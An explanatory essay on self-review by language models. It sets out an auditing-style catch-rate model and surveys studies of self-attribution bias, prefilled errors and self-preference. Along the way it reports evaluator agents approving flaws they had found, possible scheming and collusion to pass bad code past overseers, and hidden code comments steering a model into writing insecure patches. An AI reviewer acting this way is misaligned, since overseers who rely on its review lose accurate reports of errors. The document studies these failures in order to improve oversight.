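# Matching the remedy to the cause when AI models miss their own mistakes

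## Two reasons a reviewer passes its own mistakes

In self-review, a language model judges work that it, or another copy of it, produced. A language model is a program that generates text, and increasingly code and commands for other software, from patterns it learned in training. Developers use self-review because checking by people is slow and expensive, and because a second look often catches mistakes. But it also misses many, and a model will often approve a faulty program it has just written. Approving faulty work is called false acceptance.

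A false acceptance can have two causes. The reviewer may judge its own work more leniently than it would judge anyone else's, or it may lack the knowledge needed to spot the error, in which case it would accept the same error from anyone. Hiding the author's identity doesn't supply missing knowledge, and a reviewer with enough knowledge to spot the error can still be lenient. Someone who wants fewer false acceptances therefore has reason to find out which cause is at work before choosing a remedy.

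### Where models review their own work

Software is the most visible case. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that somebody reviews before it is merged. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines without writing any by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises until all the agent reviewers approve. Human review is optional. The volume of changes pushes teams toward such arrangements. In a post on writing review rules for coding agents, OpenAI reports that its weekly count of pull requests has more than doubled within a few quarters and warns that review can quickly become the bottleneck.

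Outside the laboratories, self-review is growing from a small base. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which only 8.8% received a review that the researchers could attribute to an AI product. In that group, the reviewer was usually the product that had written the code: 208,145 pull requests got a review from the same product, and 45,269 got one from a different product. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot-written pull requests in the group. The same-product count rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. These figures measure self-review only roughly, since one product can run on several underlying models and a person may also have looked at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) measured human involvement in repositories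 that contained both human-written and agent-written pull requests. Among the agent-written ones with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 57.63% and humans alone 8.08%, while the rest had reviews from both.

Models also grade their own work and check the safety of their own actions. An agent that designs web pages may score each draft and revise until the score stops rising. An assistant with access to email may have to decide whether a message is safe before sending it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that when a model checks its own action, its verdict often determines whether the action happens.

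The harm from a false acceptance depends on how easily someone can undo it. Lopopolo's team merges quickly and repairs later because, when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." That policy is sensible for an internal test version of a product, though Lopopolo adds that it would be irresponsible where output is low. A false acceptance does more harm when the error is central and hard to see. In a 2026 engineering post about long-running agents, Anthropic describes asking a single agent to build a program for making video games. The result looked finished, and characters appeared on the screen, but none of them responded to the controls because the code connecting them to the game was broken, with no visible sign of the fault. Some errors can't be undone at all, such as when an assistant has already forwarded a confidential document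 to an outsider.

### Distorted judgment and the shared knowledge gap

Suppose an agent writes a function that merges two customer lists. The function works only if a library call returns its rows in alphabetical order, but the call doesn't do that. The agent reviews the function and approves it.

In one version of the story, the model misses its error because of distorted judgment, meaning that it would flag the same error in someone else's work. It has learned that the call returns rows in no particular order, but it applies that knowledge only to other people's code.

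In the other version, the model believes that the call sorts its rows. It both wrote and reviews the function with that belief, so it would just as readily approve a stranger's function containing the same mistake. This is a shared knowledge gap, in which the reviewer cannot see the error, whoever wrote the work, because it lacks the same knowledge the author lacked. A model reviewing its own work almost inevitably has this problem. Some kinds of error are more exposed to it than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared how well models checked their own answers to different kinds of question, and suggests that a model may detect that its reasoning was shaky but fail to notice that a fluent answer is false.

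Both versions end with the same approved pull request, so you can't tell them apart from the approval alone. They differ in how the reviewer would have treated the same function if someone else had written it.

A lenient reviewer can be called "motivated" as long as the word doesn't imply intention. Distorted judgment is a difference between two verdicts, and a model could show that difference because it is scheming to get bad code past its overseers or because its earlier output biases its later assessment without any plan. Finding that a model is lenient toward its own work is therefore weak evidence that it intends to be. Khullar and colleagues compare the unplanned bias to commitment bias in people, who tend to stick with a failing course of action because they chose it. Their experiments, which changed the apparent author of an action, produced "collusion-like failures" in models they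 think very unlikely to be scheming.

### DeAngelo's definition and the catch rate

Financial auditors can fail in two similar ways. They can overlook an error in a company's accounts, or they can find it and keep quiet to please the client. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo covered both failures in one definition of audit quality. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes it as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. DeAngelo's definition is more useful here because it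 separates the ways an audit can fail, while DeFond and Zhang's describes the result an audit should deliver.

DeAngelo was writing about accounting firms. The extension to language models is original here, and it rests on analogy. It needs two quantities. The detection rate, d, is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags when the work appears to be a stranger's and nothing is at stake. The reporting rate, r, is the share of those same errors that the reviewer still flags when the work is its own. The share of its own errors that a self-reviewing model catches is then

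**catch rate = d × r**

Multiplying d by r is valid even if detecting and reporting are dependent, because r covers only the errors already counted in d. The product follows the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen. It leaves out errors that a reviewer flags in its own work but would have missed in a stranger's. Khullar and colleagues found such cases when they compared risk ratings of the same action with and without signs of the model's own authorship. They saw some large reversals toward greater severity, but these were five to ten times rarer than reversals toward leniency.

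Review quality is easier to measure in models than in auditors. Rajgopal and colleagues treat audit quality as unobservable and have to infer it from lawsuits and enforcement actions, because nobody can make an accountant repeat an audit with no memory of the client. A researcher can show a model the same faulty function in two separate conversations, attribute it to a different author in each, and count how many times the model flags a problem.

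A reviewer that reports nothing catches nothing, however much it knows, so competence and independence may be better described as multiplying than as adding. Adding them would imply that extra competence can make up for missing independence, but it can do so only up to a point, if at all. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested this on companies' internal audit departments in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, using a survey of 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 firms. They took hourly cost as a sign of competence and the audit committee's influence, relative to management's, as one sign of independence. Each trait improved financial reporting only when the other was present. Abbott and colleagues suggest that an earlier study got mixed results because it had added such traits into a single score. Their evidence supports an interaction between the two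 factors but doesn't establish exact multiplication, and it comes from people rather than AI models.

Simunic and Stein think DeAngelo emphasized the wrong factor. An auditor who conceals a known material error commits fraud and risks prison and the loss of a license, so concealment is probably about equally likely across firms, and differences in audit quality come from how well firms find errors. They allow an exception where the criteria for an error, or for a serious one, are ambiguous, because reporting then depends on judgment.

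I think the exception is more typical of language models. They have no license to lose, and code review is largely deciding whether a flaw is bad enough to block a change. Anthropic's post describes an early evaluator agent that found legitimate problems, convinced itself they were minor, and approved the work. So it isn't safe to assume that r is close to 1.

The formula also shows how much each kind of remedy could achieve at best. Removing all the distortion raises r to 1, which lifts the catch rate from dr to d. The gain is d(1 − r). Removing the whole knowledge gap raises d to 1 and, if r stays where it was, lifts the catch rate from dr to r. The gain is (1 − d)r. Subtracting one gain from the other gives

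d(1 − r) − (1 − d)r = d − r

so removing distortion has the higher ceiling exactly when d is greater than r. Put differently, the smaller factor deserves the effort. Partial improvements follow the same rule: raising r by one percentage point adds d points to the catch rate, while raising d by one adds r.

A reviewer with d = 0.9 and r = 0.4 would flag 90 of 100 errors in a stranger's work but only 36 of the same 100 in its own. Removing the distortion would raise the 36 to 90. Removing the knowledge gap would raise it only to 40, and might cost a great deal of money. If d is 0.1 and r is still 0.4, the reviewer catches 4 of its own errors. Removing the distortion raises that to 10, and removing the gap raises it to 40. The reviewer is equally lenient toward itself in both examples, so proof of leniency alone does not settle whether leniency is the thing to fix.

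The condition that r stays constant can fail. A failing test is harder to dismiss than a vague suspicion, so a reviewer might report newly detectable errors at a higher rate r′, and closing the gap would then gain (1 − d)r′. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.4, this changes little, because even if r′ were 1, closing the gap would gain 10 errors in 100, compared with 54 for removing the distortion. With d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, it could reverse the choice. Removing the distortion gains 30 errors in 100, while closing the gap gains 20 if the reporting rate stays the same and 40 if it becomes perfect. The rule is therefore dependable only when the two factors are far apart.

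It also compares only the most each remedy could gain, not the resources each one takes. A remedy for the larger factor may still be worth using if it takes no extra resources. The catch rate counts only real errors, so a reviewer that objected to everything would score a perfect 1 and be useless. Any measurement of d and r therefore also needs a count of false alarms.

### Three hard cases

The definitions sort the two versions of the customer-list story easily enough. Real reviewers are messier.

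**The reviewer has the knowledge but doesn't use it unprompted.** For example, a model may know that a library call returns unsorted rows, and would say so if asked, but not think of it while reviewing. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge each of its answers, and then answer again. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. When it answered again, it changed 27% of those endorsed errors, and about 28% to 40% of its changes succeeded. Gemma could therefore produce the right answer for roughly one in ten of the errors it had endorsed. The team also found that a signal inside the network, recorded just after the answer, predicted which revisions would succeed somewhat better than chance, while Gemma's stated confidence and other outward signs did not.

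If a reviewer has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it even on a stranger's work, the failure counts as a knowledge gap, although "lacks" is a poor word for it. It lowers d and leaves r unchanged. The same goes for a reviewer that notices problems but excuses them in everyone's work. Anthropic's evaluator may have been doing this, but the post doesn't report how it treated work from other sources. The value of d also depends on how the model is asked. For example, Anthropic's evaluator tested superficially and let subtle bugs through, and several rounds of rewriting its instructions made it a much better tester. Some of what looks like missing knowledge is therefore a missing instruction, which is easy to supply, but not all of it is, because the improved version still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

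**A reviewer may pass its own wrong answer because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to get the answer right.** This shared knowledge gap is easy to mistake for distortion, in which the model judges an answer more leniently because the answer is its own. If the model would accept the same answer from someone else, the cause is the knowledge gap.

A model's own errors are the ones it found convincing enough to give as answers, so they are not a random sample of errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined six models that checked answers to questions about medical images, and found that all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. After adjustment for how permissive each checker was in general and how readily checkers in general accepted each model's errors, the odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when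 the answer was its own. A knowledge gap alone would produce this large effect, even without favoritism, because the questions a model gets wrong are the ones on which its beliefs are wrong, and the adjustments don't remove that overlap.

Kumaran and colleagues' results fit the same reading. Gemma leaned heavily toward "yes" when it judged its own answers, and the lean shrank when the researchers gave it less plausible answers it had not written. On a scale where zero means no lean, it went from −1.34 for Gemma's own answers to −0.78 for plausible substitutes and −0.14 for unrelated ones. Plausibility therefore accounts for part of the leniency. The remaining difference between Gemma's own answers and the plausible substitutes could be distortion, or Gemma could have found its own answers more plausible than the substitutes. To tell these apart, a researcher has to keep the answer the same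 and change only its apparent author.

**The reviewer favors text that resembles its own.** Language models acting as judges tend to favor their own output, which is called self-preference. Sometimes the preference is justified because a strong model's answers are better. Khullar and colleagues review earlier research that traced some self-preference to familiarity: models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. A reviewer may therefore favor its own text without recognizing that it wrote it.

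A reviewer's judgment is also distorted if it approves a mistake because the style is familiar. Style is a sign of authorship, like a label or the work's place in the conversation, and a reviewer can respond to such a sign without concluding that the work is its own. Suppose somebody rewrites the customer-list function in an unfamiliar style and leaves the bug in. If the reviewer now objects, it had the knowledge to catch the bug, but something about the original presentation suppressed it. If the reviewer still approves the function, familiarity wasn't the obstacle, and the mistake is again attributed to a knowledge gap.

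If a reviewer sees a stranger's name on the work but still recognizes the familiar style, it may be nearly as lenient as before. It then flags few errors under either name, so d comes out too low and r too high, and leniency is mistaken for ignorance. Anthropic's engineers saw a similar problem when they gave the judging to a separate agent. This helped, but the new judge was still inclined to be generous toward text from language models.

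### What each cause calls for

Remedies for distorted judgment change the circumstances of the review without changing what the reviewer knows. Developers can remove or disguise the signs of authorship. They can hold the review in a fresh context, a new conversation where the reviewer sees the work but not the exchange that produced it. They can arrange rewards so that the reviewer gains nothing from approval, and they can try to prevent collusion, in which author and reviewer act together to pass work that an honest review would stop. Remedies for a shared knowledge gap have to bring in something the author didn't have, such as a different model that makes different mistakes, a tool like a test run or a proof checker, a human expert, or a set of problems with known answers. Using a different model belongs to both groups, because it changes what the reviewer knows and the reviewer is no longer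 judging itself.

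## Testing for distorted judgment by changing the apparent author

To find out which cause applies in the customer-list story, a researcher can leave the function unchanged, vary its apparent author, and ask the model to judge it each time. If the model objects only when the function seems to be someone else's work, that suggests distorted judgment. A model's answers vary between runs, so one pair of judgments proves little. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pieces of work and compare how often the model objects under each apparent author.

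The test has to include sound work as well as faulty work, because faulty work alone can't show whether a reviewer's leniency toward its own work also prevents false alarms. Suppose a reviewer flags 90 of 100 faulty functions when they seem to be a stranger's and 50 when they seem to be its own. If it flags 10 of 100 sound functions under either name, its leniency lets 40 more errors through without preventing any false alarms. If it instead flags 50 sound functions when they seem to be a stranger's and 10 when they seem to be its own, it is less strict about everything it seems to have written, and hiding the author would catch 40 more errors but also raise 40 more false alarms.

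A researcher can change the apparent author for a chat model in two ways. One is to state it in words, as in "you wrote this." The other is to choose which turn of the conversation contains the text, since the model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each tagged as the user's or the assistant's. Text in an assistant turn looks like the model's own earlier output, even if the researcher put it there, a technique called prefilling.

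### Planting the same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) varied an error's apparent author by changing where the error appeared in the conversation. In one condition, a wrong answer or faulty solution appeared in the model's own turn, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same error appeared in the user's message, and the model replied to it. The test items were 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, 1,313 school arithmetic problems, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. A model succeeded on an item if it reached the correct answer.

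Tsui summarizes the difference between the two conditions as a "blind spot":

**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)**

A value of 0 means the model recovers equally well in both places. A value of 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own turn, although it can fix some of them in the user's. The fraction in brackets is a rough stand-in for the reporting rate r, so the average blind spot of 64.5% that Tsui found across 14 open models corresponds to an r of about 0.36. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The pattern also appeared in two closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors, such as "the letter after A is C", in the user's turn but 42.7% of the same errors in its own, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap.

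Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue. This shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was the user's. "Wait" contains no arithmetic, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct the errors. But the word is also a hint that something is wrong, and the hint was always correct because every planted answer was wrong. The test therefore doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

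Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no phrase like "wait" or "hold on," so models train on few examples of an assistant correcting itself. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with many such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which train on a lot of this kind of text, had small or negative blind spots.

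In these experiments, unlike in a review, nobody asked the model to check anything. When the error was in its own turn, the model could stop there, and it often did. Some of the 64.5% may therefore reflect a failure to start checking rather than lenient judgment of its own work.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) closed this loophole by telling the model in every condition to audit its reasoning and name any wrong step. They planted a false claim in the model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and in the comparison conditions repeated it in a user message, a tool's response, or a block of stored memory. They then measured how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside source raised that rate significantly, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In logic puzzles, for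 example, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93.3% of the time when a user seemed to assert it. Each combination used only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

The comparison conditions showed the model the claim a second time, which might have drawn attention to it. Chen and colleagues checked this by repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with neutral tags had a larger effect, raising the rate from 16.7% to 40.0% for Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic. Presenting the claim as stored memory raised it to 70.0%. Nearly half of the improvement with stored memory therefore came from making the claim a separate object that the model could refer to, without changing its apparent source.

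The models also often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step. When Chen and colleagues scored only final answers, the differences between conditions became small and statistically insignificant. In Tsui's tests, final answers did differ sharply between conditions, perhaps because those models had received no instruction to check. Correcting an error without reporting it may be good enough for an agent that only has to get the answer right, but not for a reviewer whose job is to report errors, because people who rely on the review won't learn about the error.

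### Errors the models made themselves

A planted error makes a clean experiment because the researcher can choose one that the model can fix, but that choice also determines how large the distortion looks. If d, the detection rate on a stranger's work, is close to 1, almost every error the reviewer misses in its own work counts as distortion, because ignorance can explain very few of them. The errors a model makes in real use are ones it accepted as correct, and it may still accept them when they are attributed to another author.

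Tsui also tested this, using errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in maths problems and factual questions. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models reached the correct answer in between 4.3% and 10.8% of cases. Excluding the two hardest sources of competition problems raised the maths results to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

This affects the choice of remedy because removing distortion gains d(1 − r). On the planted arithmetic errors, that is the difference between 88.1% and 18.3%, or about 70 errors in 100. For the natural errors, r is zero because the sample contains only errors that the model had let stand, so the gain is d, between 4 and 11 errors in 100. A developer who had seen only the planted-error result would expect far too much from hiding the author. Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and isn't an estimate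 of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

The experiment doesn't establish that missing knowledge explains all of the other 89% to 96% of errors. Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the right answer, and a reviewer can notice that a proof is broken without being able to fix it. The model may also have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, even when the work appeared to be a user's. Tsui therefore treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound could be too high, because a second attempt at a hard question sometimes succeeds by luck.

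### Ratings of finished work

The experiments by Khullar and colleagues come closer to code review. They asked models to write patches (proposed changes to existing code) for real software problems and then rate how correct each patch was. They ran the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's turn in a fresh context. In the "same-turn" condition, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In the "previous-turn" condition, the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The whole study covered ten models and several kinds of task, and the bias appeared in every model, though not on every task.

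Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC fell from 0.99 at baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. With ties counted as half, the reviewer misordered about 1 pair in 100 at baseline and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn condition.

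Because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, adding a point to every patch would leave it unchanged. The fall in AUROC therefore means that broken patches gained more than working ones, perhaps partly because working patches were already near the top of the scale. Either way, changing the passing mark cannot fully restore the lost separation. A uniform rise in ratings also does harm if the passing mark stays the same. In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues used comments hidden in the code to steer the model into writing an insecure patch. A reviewer was then five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the reviewer's own.

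In a fresh context, the models ranked their own naturally occurring broken patches below working ones almost perfectly. This looks very different from Tsui's 4.3% to 10.8%, but Tsui used much smaller models and required a full correction, while a low rating requires only a suspicion. AUROC also isn't a detection rate, since a reviewer can rank a broken patch below a working one and still approve both. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that models never have the knowledge to catch their own mistakes. Here they had most of that knowledge, but the same-turn and previous-turn formats kept them from using some of it.

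The baseline differs from the other two conditions in more than apparent authorship, because a fresh context also removes the exchange that produced the patch. Models might give kinder answers to any follow-up question. To check, Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches in the same formats. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the layout presented them as Sonnet's own. Across pairs of models, the inflation was concentrated where the rater had written the patch, so the layout alone wasn't enough to cause it.

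A fixed set of faulty patches is therefore an easy, reusable, but potentially misleading test of a reviewer. Another model or a person will usually have written the patches, and the reviewer may judge them very well but could do much worse on its own. The pattern had exceptions, though. In 200 prepared scenarios involving phishing emails, malware warnings and the like, models gave lower risk ratings to actions that the layout falsely attributed to them. Some models were also sometimes more lenient toward insecure code or ethically fraught stories that the layout falsely presented as theirs.

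Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This seems at odds with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Reasoning models have practice in interrupting a calculation that is going wrong, but that practice doesn't necessarily make them stricter about a patch they have already finished.

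### When a label is enough

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its risk ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. They left an insecure patch in the user's turn and told the reviewing model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its origin. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these three conditions. Moving the patch to the model's own turn lowered the ratings by much more.

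Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels did matter. To remove writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences. None of the models had written any of the sentences, so none could recognize its own prose. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

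In the main experiment, each judge rated 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored about equally when it didn't know the source. Every selection appeared once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to another language model. Crossing the label with the true source gives a 2×2 design, with these average scores:

| True source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
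|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label changes the score by about 0.43 points (across a row), while changing the true source makes almost no difference (down a column). Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs for quality, so the near-zero difference between sources mainly confirms that the matching worked. The more useful finding is that the label changed the score by the same amount whether it was true or false.

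All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled "own" than when they were labeled "other." Chae and colleagues compared both sets of scores with scores for unlabeled selections. Six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "own," GPT-5.5 only lowered them under "other," and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both. The difference between the two labels therefore doesn't show which score changed. GPT-5.5 appears to favor itself, but it scored selections labeled "own" about the same as unlabeled ones. Hiding the author would have corrected its low scores for work labeled "other," with little effect on its scores for work labeled "own."

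The results here and in the code experiments are closer than they sound, even though labels seemed to matter here and hardly at all there. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full research proposals, rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.196 on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues would have called an effect of that size weak, because they were comparing it with the much larger effect of layout. Chae and colleagues had no such comparison, and they had enough ratings to show that a small effect was real.

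The tasks probably explain some of the remaining difference. A reviewer that spots an insecure database query has a firm basis for its rating, whoever wrote the query. Whether 20 story elements make an original combination is a matter of taste, and a judge with little else to go on may rely on the label. The label was also the only obvious clue to who wrote a list of ready-made sentences, while a patch contains other clues. But even on subjective questions, a label didn't always raise scores. It made research proposals score higher for novelty and excitement but lower for feasibility. These explanations are still guesses, because no experiment has varied the kind of label and the kind of task together, and the two groups also used different models.

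The safest test for a developer indicates authorship in the same way the reviewer will see it in practice. For example, a coding agent that reviews its patch at the end of a long session sees the patch in its own earlier turns, so a test that only adds "you wrote this" to a user's message could miss most of the bias.

### People judging their own disguised arguments

Psychologists have run a similar swap on people. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 online participants to solve five short logic problems and justify each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the argument was actually the participant's own. To make the swap believable, the researchers told participants that they had originally given a different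 answer.

Just over half the participants later said that they had noticed, and Trouche and colleagues excluded them. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often (66%) than those for valid ones (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the rates were nearly the same, at 58% overall, 69% for invalid answers and 43% for valid ones.

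The second experiment also recorded how people treated their arguments while they still knew they had written them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could revise it. Among those who later missed the swap, 20% abandoned an invalid answer at this stage and 24% abandoned a valid one, so having to justify an answer did not weed out the bad ones. When they later took the arguments for someone else's, they became both stricter and more accurate. Similarly, the separation between good and bad code patches was better in the condition without signs of self-authorship.

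The experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of disagreement, though, because the disguised argument both seemed to come from a stranger and contradicted the answer participants believed they had given. People examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever made it, and Trouche and colleagues describe their own finding in those terms. A reviewer in a fresh context usually hasn't committed to a rival answer, so the human result may overstate what changing the apparent author can achieve.

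A later study by the same team, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), used estimates instead of arguments. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then received advice. On some questions, their own earlier estimate was presented as the advice, and another figure was presented as their own. Those who missed the switch still leaned toward the number they believed was theirs. The study also describes an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, who varied the label and the true source independently, much as Chae and colleagues did. People gave a forecast extra weight if it was really theirs, even when it was labeled as someone else's, and also if the experimenter merely said it was theirs. In Khullar and colleagues' code experiments, by contrast, the bias generally appeared only when the model had written the patch and also saw it in its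 own turn. In Chae and colleagues' story task, the bias depended only on the label.

### What the swap cannot show

About half of Trouche and colleagues' participants noticed that the apparent author had been changed, and models sometimes notice too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' turns that argued against preferences the models had consistently expressed, such as for indie games over blockbusters. They then asked each model whether it had written everything attributed to it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

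Planted errors can therefore exaggerate distortion when the researcher picks errors that the model can easily fix, and hide it when the model doesn't treat the planted text as its own. The second problem might explain why Khullar and colleagues found so little bias toward other models' patches. Asking the model whether the text is its own would make it hard to rule this out, because Wang and colleagues found that models often drifted back to their usual preference while still identifying the inserted text as theirs. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim a successful coding session as their own than a failed one. If a model is less likely to claim failed work, the swap will be least convincing on faulty patches, which matter most for the test.

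Using the model's real errors avoids the problem of foreign text, but the reviewer may approve the error under both names. This can happen because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to catch the error or doesn't use it. It can also happen because the reviewer responds to a familiar style even under a stranger's name, which is why disguising style matters, or because it gains something from approving work, whoever wrote it. To separate missing knowledge from the other causes, a researcher needs a matched-error control, which checks whether the reviewer can catch a comparable error in other work.

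A clear difference between the verdicts also leaves open what caused it. Tsui's design changes the role tag and the position of the error together, so Tsui claims an effect of "conversational role" rather than authorship. Moving a patch into a fresh context changes even more at once. Which of these changes caused the difference may not matter to a developer who only wants the errors caught, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to remove the author's name and leave the rest of the conversation in place.

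## Testing for missing knowledge

Missing knowledge is only one possible reason a reviewer approves the customer-list function under either name. To test for it, researchers keep the question the same and change what the reviewer sees. They can replace the reviewer's wrong answer with another model's, have a group of models judge one another's errors, or remove the answer and ask the reviewer to solve the problem again.

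### Replacing the judge's error with another model's

In many studies of self-preference, a model has to choose the better of two answers, one of them its own. Choosing its own wrong answer over another model's right one counts as bias. But a model that can't tell which answer is right, and guesses, will choose its own wrong answer half the time without favoring itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

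1. Pick a question that the judge got wrong and another model, the reference, got right.
2. Show the judge both answers without names, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.
4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 2.

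In symbols, if s(a, b) is the probability that the judge votes for answer a over answer b,

**Δs = s(own wrong answer, reference) − s(other model's wrong answer, reference)**

The average of Δs over many questions is the self-preference that remains after the control. For the guessing judge, this average is 50% − 50% = 0. On tasks with no single right answer, such as translation, an answer counts as wrong if outside models judged it worse than the reference.

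The same subtraction works for the catch rate. A reviewer misses a share 1 − dr of its own errors and 1 − d of a stranger's, and

(1 − dr) − (1 − d) = d(1 − r)

which is the most that removing distortion can gain. The result holds only if the replacement errors are as hard to catch as the reviewer's own.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the remainder was negative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, which would have looked like bias without the control, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 35.2% of the time.

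The results behind the average vary widely between models. On competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and for other models' 34.1% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's figures on MMLU were 65.4% and 42.1%. Both are among the larger models in the study, which tended to keep more of their self-preference, although Llama 3.3 70B kept none on the maths problems. Strong models also make few errors to test, so their figures are rough. Qwen2.5-72B's maths result is based on only 20 wrong answers. At the other extreme, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries of one set of news articles 47.2% of the time, but for other models' inferior summaries 70.0% of the time. Negative results like this lower the average remainder.

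Nearly all the judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, date from 2024 or earlier. If self-preference grows with a model's size or skill, 10.4% may be too low for current models.

The small remainder doesn't conflict with the larger effects that Khullar and colleagues found when a patch appeared in the model's own turn. Roytburg and colleagues showed their judges unnamed answers in a fresh context, where the judges could identify the author only from content and style. Their result provides little evidence about an agent that writes a patch and reviews it at the end of the same session.

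### Deserved and harmful self-preference

A model that votes for itself because its answer is better isn't biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated deserved from harmful self-preference by using maths, general knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. Each of 11 judges compared its answers with those of the same seven other models. The analysis used only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right:

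- **Deserved share:** of the judge's votes for itself, the share in which its own answer was right.
- **Harmful share:** of the questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, the share in which it voted for itself anyway.

Qwen2.5-72B had a deserved share of about 97% on maths and a harmful share of 86%. Its votes for itself were almost always correct, but when it had made a mistake, it rarely voted for the better answer. Stronger models generally had higher harmful shares on maths and general knowledge, which Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

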